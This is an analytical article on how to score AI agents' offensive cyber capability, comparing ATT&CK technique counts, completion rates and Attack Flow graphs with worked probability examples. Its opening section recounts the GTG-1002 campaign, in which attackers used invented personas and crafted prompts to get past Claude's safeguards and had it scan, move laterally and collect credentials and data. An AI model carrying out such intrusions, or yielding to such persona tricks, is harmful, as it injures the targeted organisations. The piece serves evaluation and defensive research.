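In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage operation in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic calls the group behind it GTG-1002, and MITRE describes the group as probably linked to China. The group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemicals and government, but only a small number of the intrusions succeeded, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

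GTG-1002 ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security testing tools. The group connected Claude to open-source attack tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Claude could then run the tools itself, read the results and decide what to try next.

In one attack that Guru and colleagues describe, Claude scanned the victim's internet-facing services and found a web server with a flaw that let outsiders send requests through it. Claude used the server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network. There it collected login keys and access tokens, some from the service where the victim stored its secrets, and used them to reach other systems. It changed its approach when it encountered unexpected systems. It then gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records, and a human directed the final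 download.

Claude needed the flaw in the web server to reach the keys, and the keys to reach the other systems, but the operation's ATT&CK profile looks ordinary.

| | Techniques | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Median account | 16 | – |
| GTG-1002 | 30, across 13 tactics | 100, the maximum |
| Several other accounts | More than 30 | Low |

Dozens of medium-risk accounts had ATT&CK profiles comparable to GTG-1002's. A user who asked for sample code for 35 techniques without having a target in mind would have a longer list of techniques than a group that broke into government networks.

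The case shows that a technique count can be a very misleading measure of an attacker. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' explanation that GTG-1002 stood out because of how it used an agent to chain techniques. None of the three parts of the score measures chaining directly, and a state-backed group that broke into government systems would score high on threat and impact however it organised the work. The explanation is plausible, but it comes from the investigators' reading of a single operation. Controlled tests such as the Incalmo experiment, which changed the agent's software while keeping similar actions available, better isolate the effect of chaining.

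It is also hard to tell how much of the chaining Claude did. According to MITRE, human operators broke the attacks into separate tasks and used invented personas and carefully written prompts to get around the model's safeguards. Claude made many decisions within and between stages, but people chose the strategy and kept control of the most consequential steps.

### Two lists for one operation

Even the figure of 30 techniques is open to dispute. MITRE's own ATT&CK entry for the operation, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. All 26 cite Anthropic's public report from November, whereas Guru and colleagues could draw on the company's internal data.

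The counts of 26 and 30 are close, but the lists have an important disagreement about lateral movement. Guru and colleagues record that the attackers logged in to other machines over SSH, exploited remote services inside the network and compressed the data they had collected. None of these is on MITRE's list. MITRE's description of the operation mentions lateral movement, but its list contains no technique under that tactic. MITRE puts the use of stolen credentials on internal systems under Valid Accounts, which ATT&CK does not class as lateral movement.

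An analyst using MITRE's list would therefore miss the strongest marker of risk in Anthropic's data, even in the operation that scored highest.

### The missing entry for orchestration

All 13,873 observations fitted existing ATT&CK categories. This is consistent with research released around the Black Hat conference in August. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports that the research found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the methods defenders already face.

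Guru and colleagues argue that ATT&CK has no technique numbers for the behaviour that made GTG-1002 unusual: an AI agent that runs a whole chain of attack stages, decides where to go next, and acts without a human. MITRE's entry for the operation records traces of this behaviour under other headings. It lists the servers that gave Claude its tools as compromised infrastructure, and notes that they coordinated several tools at once and kept track of the operation between sessions. It also lists Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence, for the attackers' access to Claude Code. That technique could also apply to a fraudster who used a chatbot only to correct the spelling in phishing emails.

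Anthropic was already discussing changes to ATT&CK with MITRE when the study appeared in June 2026. Version 20 followed in October. Rees counts nine additions in the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, including Anti-Automation Evasion and direct and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds instructions to an AI system. In *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) also mentions the theft of data through AI agents and the theft of app-specific passwords, which intruders use to get around multi-factor authentication.

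None of these covers an agent that directs an intrusion. Prompt injection concerns attacks on an AI system. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes ATLAS, a separate MITRE catalogue that also concerns such attacks. As of early December 2026, MITRE does not seem to have given orchestration an ATT&CK ID.

MITRE's new entry for the AI-assisted breach in Mexico appears to cover the intrusions described in Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, reports that an unidentified attacker used commercial AI to break into 11 government organisations and a city's water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. The AI identified a nearby industrial network without any prompting about industrial equipment. ATT&CK can record the scan that found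 the network, but it has no entry to show that the model, not the attacker, singled it out.

MITRE would have practical difficulty adding one because ATT&CK relies mostly on public incident reports, and investigators usually can't tell from a victim's logs whether a person or a model decided to log in to a particular server. Anthropic could tell in the GTG-1002 case because it could see the attackers' sessions. If the attackers had run a downloaded model on their own computers, investigators would have had to infer its role from clues such as the speed of the attack.

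Adding an ordinary new technique would also do little for anyone who counts techniques, because it would raise GTG-1002's total only from 30 to 31, still below that of some low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues instead propose a set of categories that cut across the existing ones and identify autonomous decisions linking several techniques. MITRE's Attack Flow can already record which action led to which, so it could naturally be extended to record who or what made each decision.

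Guru and colleagues expect that as the riskier techniques spread to all attackers, the main difference between attackers will become the harness they build around a model. But harnesses are spreading too. By the end of October, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) was warning of intrusions by attackers using ARTEX and similar ready-made agent frameworks. Attackers can use these without the skill to build their own, so having a harness may soon reveal as little about an attacker as a list of 16 techniques does.

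Reports of AI carrying out attacks are becoming more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of reported cases, lists 177 incidents involving AI in 2026, up to 17 November. AI did some of the attack work in 79 of them, compared with 13 of 80 in 2025. The record includes only attacks that somebody noticed and wrote about, so some of the increase may come from investigators looking harder for AI.

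## Why technique counts and campaign success can rank agents differently

In Anthropic's misuse data, technique counts correlated only weakly with risk (0.27), but the data don't show how often attacks succeed. An invented example lets us compare technique coverage with success directly.

Suppose a tester lists 24 techniques, two under each of 12 tactics. Agent A can perform 20 of them, and each attempt has an 80% chance of success. Agent B can perform 12 of those 20, one under each tactic, and each attempt has a 98% chance of success. If one success is enough to count a technique as demonstrated, A's coverage is 83% and B's is 50%.

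The tester then puts each agent in a network where the only route to a payroll database has 12 steps. Each step uses one of the 12 techniques that both agents know, and an agent can't start a step until the previous one has worked. If the agents get one try at each step, and success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at the next, their chances of reaching the database are:

$$\text{A: } 0.8^{12} \approx 0.07 \qquad\qquad \text{B: } 0.98^{12} \approx 0.78$$

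B, the agent with the lower coverage, succeeds about 11 times as often.

A difference in success rate that looks small on a single step becomes large over several. A succeeds on a single step 80% of the time and B 98%. Their chances of completing three steps in a row are 51% and 94%, and for six steps they are 26% and 89%. A is more likely than not to finish a chain of up to three steps, and B a chain of up to 34.

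*Autonomous Adversary* cites the Cybersecurity AI Benchmark, a collection of tests whose results suggest that doing well on isolated tasks doesn't reliably predict success in a whole operation.

Existing attack software can also have either breadth or the ability to reach a goal without the other. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues treat them as separate requirements, and found that none of 13 earlier methods and tools met both. Atomic Red Team, a library of small attack tests, covers 14 of the 15 tactics but has no planner, so a person must choose what to run next. Infection Monkey spreads through a network by itself but concentrates on getting in and moving between machines. The researchers were promoting their own planner, Bounty Hunter, which they say meets both requirements.

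### Second tries, shared failures and other routes

Real intrusions don't follow the simple formula, because agents can try again, one fault can make several steps fail, and a network may offer more than one way through. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | A finishes | B finishes |
|---|---|---|
| One try at each step | 7% | 78% |
| A second try, as likely to work as the first | 61% | 99.5% |
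| A second try that works half the time | 28% | 89% |
| A second try, but half of all first failures alert a defender who ends the attack | 22% | 88% |
| One try, but A's eight extra techniques each offer another way through a step | 30% | 78% |
| All 12 steps work or fail together | 80% | 98% |

B stays ahead in every row, but its lead varies from 18 to 72 percentage points.

A second try at each step helps A most because A fails more often. It raises A's chance of success at each step from 80% to 96%, which gives it about a 61% chance of completing all 12 steps ($0.96^{12}$). Restarting the whole attack is much less efficient. With ten runs from the start and no second tries, A would have only a 51% chance of finishing at least once, and using all ten runs would take about 47 attempts at individual steps. With a second try at each step, A never needs more than 24 attempts.

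But an agent has to notice a failure before it can try again, and some agents in *Autonomous Adversary* did not notice theirs. A second try also helps little if the agent repeats the same mistake, and if it always does, A is back at 7%.

Retries are riskier when defenders are watching. Over 12 steps, A would fail an average of 2.4 first tries and B only 0.24, so A gives defenders ten times as many failures to notice. Testing on a cyber range with no defenders therefore overstates A's performance more than B's. If defenders ended every attack at the first failure, neither agent would benefit from a second try.

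The way failures cluster can raise or lower an agent's campaign success rate, even when its average success rate per step stays the same. *Autonomous Adversary* attributes many failures to unstable test environments and to errors in handling commands and credentials. An unstable environment could affect every step in a run. Suppose that A's success rate is 95% per step in half of its runs and 65% in the other half. The average is still 80%, but A now finishes 27% of the time, because it completes more than half of the good runs. If A's failures are instead concentrated in particular techniques, with ten steps at 95% and two at 5%, the average is the same but A finishes only about once in 670 runs.

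A's extra techniques are useful if they provide alternatives. In the example, A knows two techniques for eight of the 12 tactics. If either one would be enough at each of those eight steps, A's chance of finishing rises to 30%. A could also benefit from a shortcut, but even a two-step route to the database would give it only a 64% chance, and it would need a single-step route to beat B's 78%.

### When B cannot finish

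The example favours B because the tester built the chain from techniques B knows. Suppose step 7 instead requires the agent to forge a login pass, which A can do and B can't. B's completion rate falls from 78% to zero, while A still finishes 7% of the time, or 61% if it can retry each failed step once.

A tester who used only the original network would get a correct result of 78% for that network but would not discover that B depends on a single technique for each tactic. One change to the network's defences could therefore stop B completely.

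Whether A or B would do better across many networks depends on how often B's 12 techniques are enough to complete the campaign. Suppose A's techniques are enough in every network. If the agents get one try at each step, B has the higher average completion rate when its techniques are enough in more than about 9% of networks. If they get a second try, that threshold rises to 62%.

An intelligence agency with one target wants whichever agent can get into that target, while a criminal gang can attack anyone, so it cares about how many networks an agent breaks into. If B's techniques were enough in only 50 of 1,000 networks and each agent had one try at each step, B would break into about 39 networks on average and A into about 69.

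An attacker could also combine the two agents. If a harness gave step 7 to A and the other 11 steps to B, the pair would finish 64% of the time, while neither agent alone could finish more than 7% of the time without second tries. A technique that works only 80% of the time can therefore be valuable if it fills the one gap in an otherwise reliable agent. A tester who measured only completion on the original network would have no reason to look for such a technique.

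### Five scores for the same two agents

The next table shows both agents' scores under five rules, with one try at each step of the original chain. Weighted coverage here credits each technique in proportion to how often it works.

| Score | A | B | What it rewards | How someone could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coverage | 83% | 50% | Knowing many techniques | Count one lucky success, or choose a list that suits the agent |
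| Tactic coverage | 100% | 100% | Having some method for every goal | Use the easiest technique under each tactic |
| Weighted coverage | 67% | 49% | Techniques that work often or matter most | Choose the weights after seeing the results |
| Furthest step, average of all runs | 3.7 of 12 | 10.5 of 12 | Progress along one route | Split early steps into many small ones, or report only the best run |
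| Completion rate | 7% | 78% | Finishing one route reliably | Build the route from techniques the agent knows, or supply the hardest passwords |

Each agent has at least one technique for every tactic, so they all score 100% on tactic coverage and it can't distinguish them. An agent whose techniques worked one time in a hundred would also score 100% if the tester allowed enough attempts.

Weighting techniques by importance alone cannot put B ahead, because A covers every technique that B covers. Weighting by reliability alone narrows the gap but doesn't close it. To rank B first, the tester would have to weight by both and treat each of the 12 shared techniques as about three times as important as the others. The tester might have a good reason to do that, such as evidence that most intrusions depend on those techniques. But a company could also choose weights that make its agent look harmless,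 and a vendor could choose weights that make one look impressive.

Scoring by the furthest step reached ranks B first and gives A credit for partial progress, but the score depends on how the designer divides the chain into steps. If the designer split the first step into nine small ones that always succeed or fail together, the chain would have 20 steps, and A's average progress would rise from 31% to 51% with no change in its behavior. Reporting the best of ten runs would raise A's score even more, since A has about an even chance of reaching the end at least once.

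Completion rate is the hardest score to inflate with trivial techniques, because knowing 50 ways to list files won't get an agent into the database. But it also depends on how much of the campaign the tester supplies. If the tester gives agent A the results of the first nine steps, A has only three left and finishes 51% of the time. A far more capable agent that started from nothing could have the same completion rate.

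A stricter coverage score would include part of what completion measures. Hackländer-Jansen and colleagues require coverage to be coherent. For example, once an attacker has gained higher permissions, later commands should run with those permissions. Under this rule, an agent would get no credit for a command that worked only because the tester had already logged in as an administrator. This would remove some unearned credit, but A's coverage could still be higher than B's.

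### When the unit changes

Testers who use raw coverage still have to decide what to count, because ATT&CK techniques vary in breadth. OS Credential Dumping, for example, covers stealing passwords from several parts of an operating system, including the Security Account Manager, where Windows stores local passwords, and the memory of a Windows process called LSASS. An agent that can use only one of these sources gets full credit if the tester counts techniques, but credit for only one of several items if the tester counts sub-techniques.

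Sub-techniques aren't a uniform unit either. Strom and colleagues explain that some techniques have none because they don't divide naturally. They also say analysts should assign an example to a sub-technique if the evidence is specific enough and otherwise to the broader technique, but not to both. More detailed logs can therefore change an agent's totals. An agent that stole passwords from two sources on a computer gets two sub-techniques if the logs show both sources, but one technique if they show only that it stole passwords.

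Counting procedures would be more precise, but there is no complete list of them, so a percentage would have no fixed denominator. Strom and colleagues point out that nobody can know every procedure in advance because attackers keep changing their methods.

Feffer seeks a middle way by counting implementations. An implementation leaves out incidental details, such as which group used which file name, but keeps differences in how the technique works. MITRE's team built a catalogue of implementations by combining ATT&CK's examples with tests from Atomic Red Team and using a language model to sort the material into a common structure. The catalogue's total can serve as the denominator for a coverage percentage, but it includes only the implementations that the team and its model identified.

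This unit could reverse the ranking of A and B. Suppose each of the 24 techniques has eight implementations, making 192 in total. A knows one way of performing each of its 20 techniques, and B knows five ways of performing each of its 12.

| Unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Techniques | 20 of 24 (83%) | 12 of 24 (50%) |
| Implementations | 20 of 192 (10%) | 60 of 192 (31%) |

Knowing several implementations might also explain why B is so reliable, since it has others to fall back on when one doesn't work.

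Feffer developed implementation coverage for defenders and paired it with two measures of quality: how hard a detection signal is to evade and how well it distinguishes an attack from normal activity. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Putting Detection Coverage to the Test* applies this approach to 144 detection rules and concludes that ATT&CK labels alone don't show how deep or good the coverage is. An attacker's score would also need a measure of quality, such as how often each implementation works.

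### When the catalogue changes

MITRE's revisions to ATT&CK can also change an agent's score. The largest change to what counts as a technique came in July 2020, when MITRE (2020) introduced sub-techniques and cut the number of Enterprise techniques from 266 to 156. Some techniques had been much broader than others, and MITRE wanted to make them more similar in breadth. An agent that could perform 80 of the old techniques would have scored 30%. If the revision had merged 30 of those 80 into ten broader ones, the agent would have had 60 of the new techniques and scored 38% with the same abilities.

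The list has grown since then, so an agent with the same abilities now covers a smaller percentage of it. The next table shows this for a hypothetical agent that could perform 78 techniques in 2020 and has not changed, assuming that all 78 stayed on the list through every revision. The 2022 figure comes from Virkud and colleagues, and the later ones come from MITRE's release notes for October 2025, April 2026 and October 2026.

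| ATT&CK version | Enterprise techniques | Agent's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Version 7 (July 2020) | 156 | 50% |
| Version 11 (2022) | 191 | 41% |
| Version 18 (October 2025) | 216 | 36% |
| Version 19 (April 2026) | 222 | 35% |
| Version 20 (October 2026) | 227 | 34% |

ATT&CK changes little within a single year, but someone comparing studies several years apart could mistake its changes for a real difference between agents. Tactic coverage can also fall when the framework changes. An agent that disguised its files but never interfered with security software could have covered all 14 tactics in version 18, but would have covered only 14 of 15 after MITRE split Defense Evasion in two.

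Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains how customers can find and relabel their own detection rules after the split, which also reorganised the technique for impairing defences. Customers who create or edit a rule in Elastic's product can no longer choose labels from version 18 or earlier. A researcher comparing an agent tested in 2025 with one tested in 2026 has to do similar relabelling and needs the original logs, because a list of old technique numbers may not show which new entry an action belongs to.

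Testers can avoid much of this trouble by publishing the ATT&CK version, the unit and the full list used to calculate the percentage. A completion rate doesn't change when MITRE revises the catalogue, although it can change when testers alter the cyber range.

### Attack Flow as a basis for scoring

MITRE's Attack Flow could be the basis for a score that accounts for chaining. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Overview* opens with John Lambert's 2015 remark: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." A flow shows an attack as such a graph.

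In the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Introduction*, an action is one use of a technique, and an arrow from one action to another means that the second can't run until the first has succeeded. Happening earlier isn't enough to justify an arrow. If an intruder lists some files and then steals a password, an arrow should join the two only if the list helped the intruder find the password.

Conditions describe the state of the network after an action, such as "the attacker has a working password". A condition can have a true branch and a false branch, so a flow can record what happens after a failure. In the centre's example, an attacker tries to steal a password with a fraudulent email. The attacker logs in if that works and otherwise tries common passwords on many accounts.

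AND and OR operators join separate routes. After an OR, the attack continues if any of the routes has succeeded. After an AND, all of them must have succeeded. Suppose two techniques lead to the next step, and A knows both while B knows one. A can continue past either operator, but B can continue only past an OR.

| The next step needs | A's chance | B's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Either technique (OR) | 96% | 98% |
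| Both techniques (AND) | 64% | 0% |

A's technique count is twice B's in both rows. The extra technique makes A almost as reliable as B in the OR row, where either technique is enough, and is required for success in the AND row.

Testers could adapt Attack Flow to score AI agents, although MITRE didn't design it for that. Before a test, they could draw the cyber range's flow, and afterward mark each arrow where the agent used its own results to reach the next step. A 12-step chain has 11 arrows. If the tester supplied a password at step 5, the agent might still perform all 12 techniques but would complete only 10 of the 11 arrows. If the tester supplied inputs at three points, it would complete only 8. Reported alongside the completion rate, this count would measure chaining directly.

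The same record would also preserve the coverage score. *Vizualize, Understand, and Share with Attack Flow 3* (Haase, Carenzo and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that generates an ATT&CK matrix from a flow. A matrix can't be converted back into a flow because it doesn't contain the flow's arrows.

Testers could add a success rate to each action. *Threat Modeling with ATT&CK* (Schechter, Ballard and colleagues, 2024) describes a related method, the attack tree, which maps the different ways to reach a goal. Its introductory example is a burglar who could enter a house by several routes, each with its own cost, complexity, duration and chance of success. It recommends Attack Flow's drawing tool for making such trees. Using measured success rates instead of guesses, a tester could estimate A's chance of finishing a route it had never attempted. This estimate would have the same problems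 as the simple formula because failures may be connected, so the tester would still need some complete runs to check it.

Testers also need to be careful about the starting point. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Best Practices* advises authors to begin a flow with an early tactic, such as Initial Access, or with a condition stating that nobody knows how the attacker got in. A tester could similarly open with a condition stating that the agent began with a foothold, so that nobody mistakes the result for a break-in.

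Analysts using Attack Flow may still disagree about which actions depended on others. The tool also lets authors point two arrows at one action without an operator, which leaves it unclear whether the attacker needed both preceding actions. The centre accepts this when the evidence is unclear, but it would be a serious flaw in a score. An agent may also find a route that the tester never drew. The tester would then have to extend the flow after the run, and should credit the agent for reaching the goal even if it followed few of the expected arrows.

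Cunningham and Robbins describe how the newest version can draft a flow from a written report, and how a machine-learning model suggests techniques that often occur alongside those already included. This can save an investigator time and reveal gaps in the evidence, but in a test, an agent could get credit for something it never did, just because other attackers usually do it. Cunningham and Robbins tell users to check the result against the source material, and a tester would need to check each action against the agent's logs.

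### Why testers should still count techniques

Coverage is most useful for judging the test itself. It shows that the original 12-step network exercises only half of the 24 techniques, so a tester could build a second network that requires the other 12. Both agents would have a completion rate of zero there, but A would lack only four of the required techniques, while B would lack all 12. Someone who wanted to know which agent could soon become a threat to that network would learn more from the list of techniques than from the completion rates.

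Technique results also help explain why an agent fails. A completion rate of 7% could mean that A is slightly unreliable at every step or very bad at two of them, and testing each technique separately would show which. Developers might address general unreliability by teaching the agent to check its work and try again, whereas a better tool for each weak technique might be enough to fix the second problem. A defender could use the same results to strengthen the parts of a network where the agent already struggles.

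Breaking coverage down by tactic can locate weaknesses quickly, even in a large catalogue. When Virkud and colleagues combined the detection rules of three security products, they found rules for 92% of the techniques under Privilege Escalation but only 29% of those under Resource Development, a difference the overall percentage would not have shown. An agent's results could be similarly uneven, with many ways of exploring a network and hardly any of obtaining a password.

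A shared catalogue also makes it easier to compare tests. Step 7 may be a password theft in one range and a simple scan in another, so step numbers can't be compared across ranges. If both teams label their steps with the same version of ATT&CK, a reader can compare how the agents did on the techniques that appear in both. The conditions still have to be similar, because a technique that works on an unprotected machine may fail on a well-defended one.

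When complete runs rarely succeed, testing each technique separately can be more informative. If A gets ten runs on the original chain, it has a 49% chance of finishing none of them, which would make it look incapable of the attack. Ten attempts at each of the 12 techniques would almost certainly produce successes with all of them, showing that A knows the techniques but can't perform them reliably. If the tester then repeated the complete attack with second tries allowed, A would probably reach the database in about six runs out of ten.
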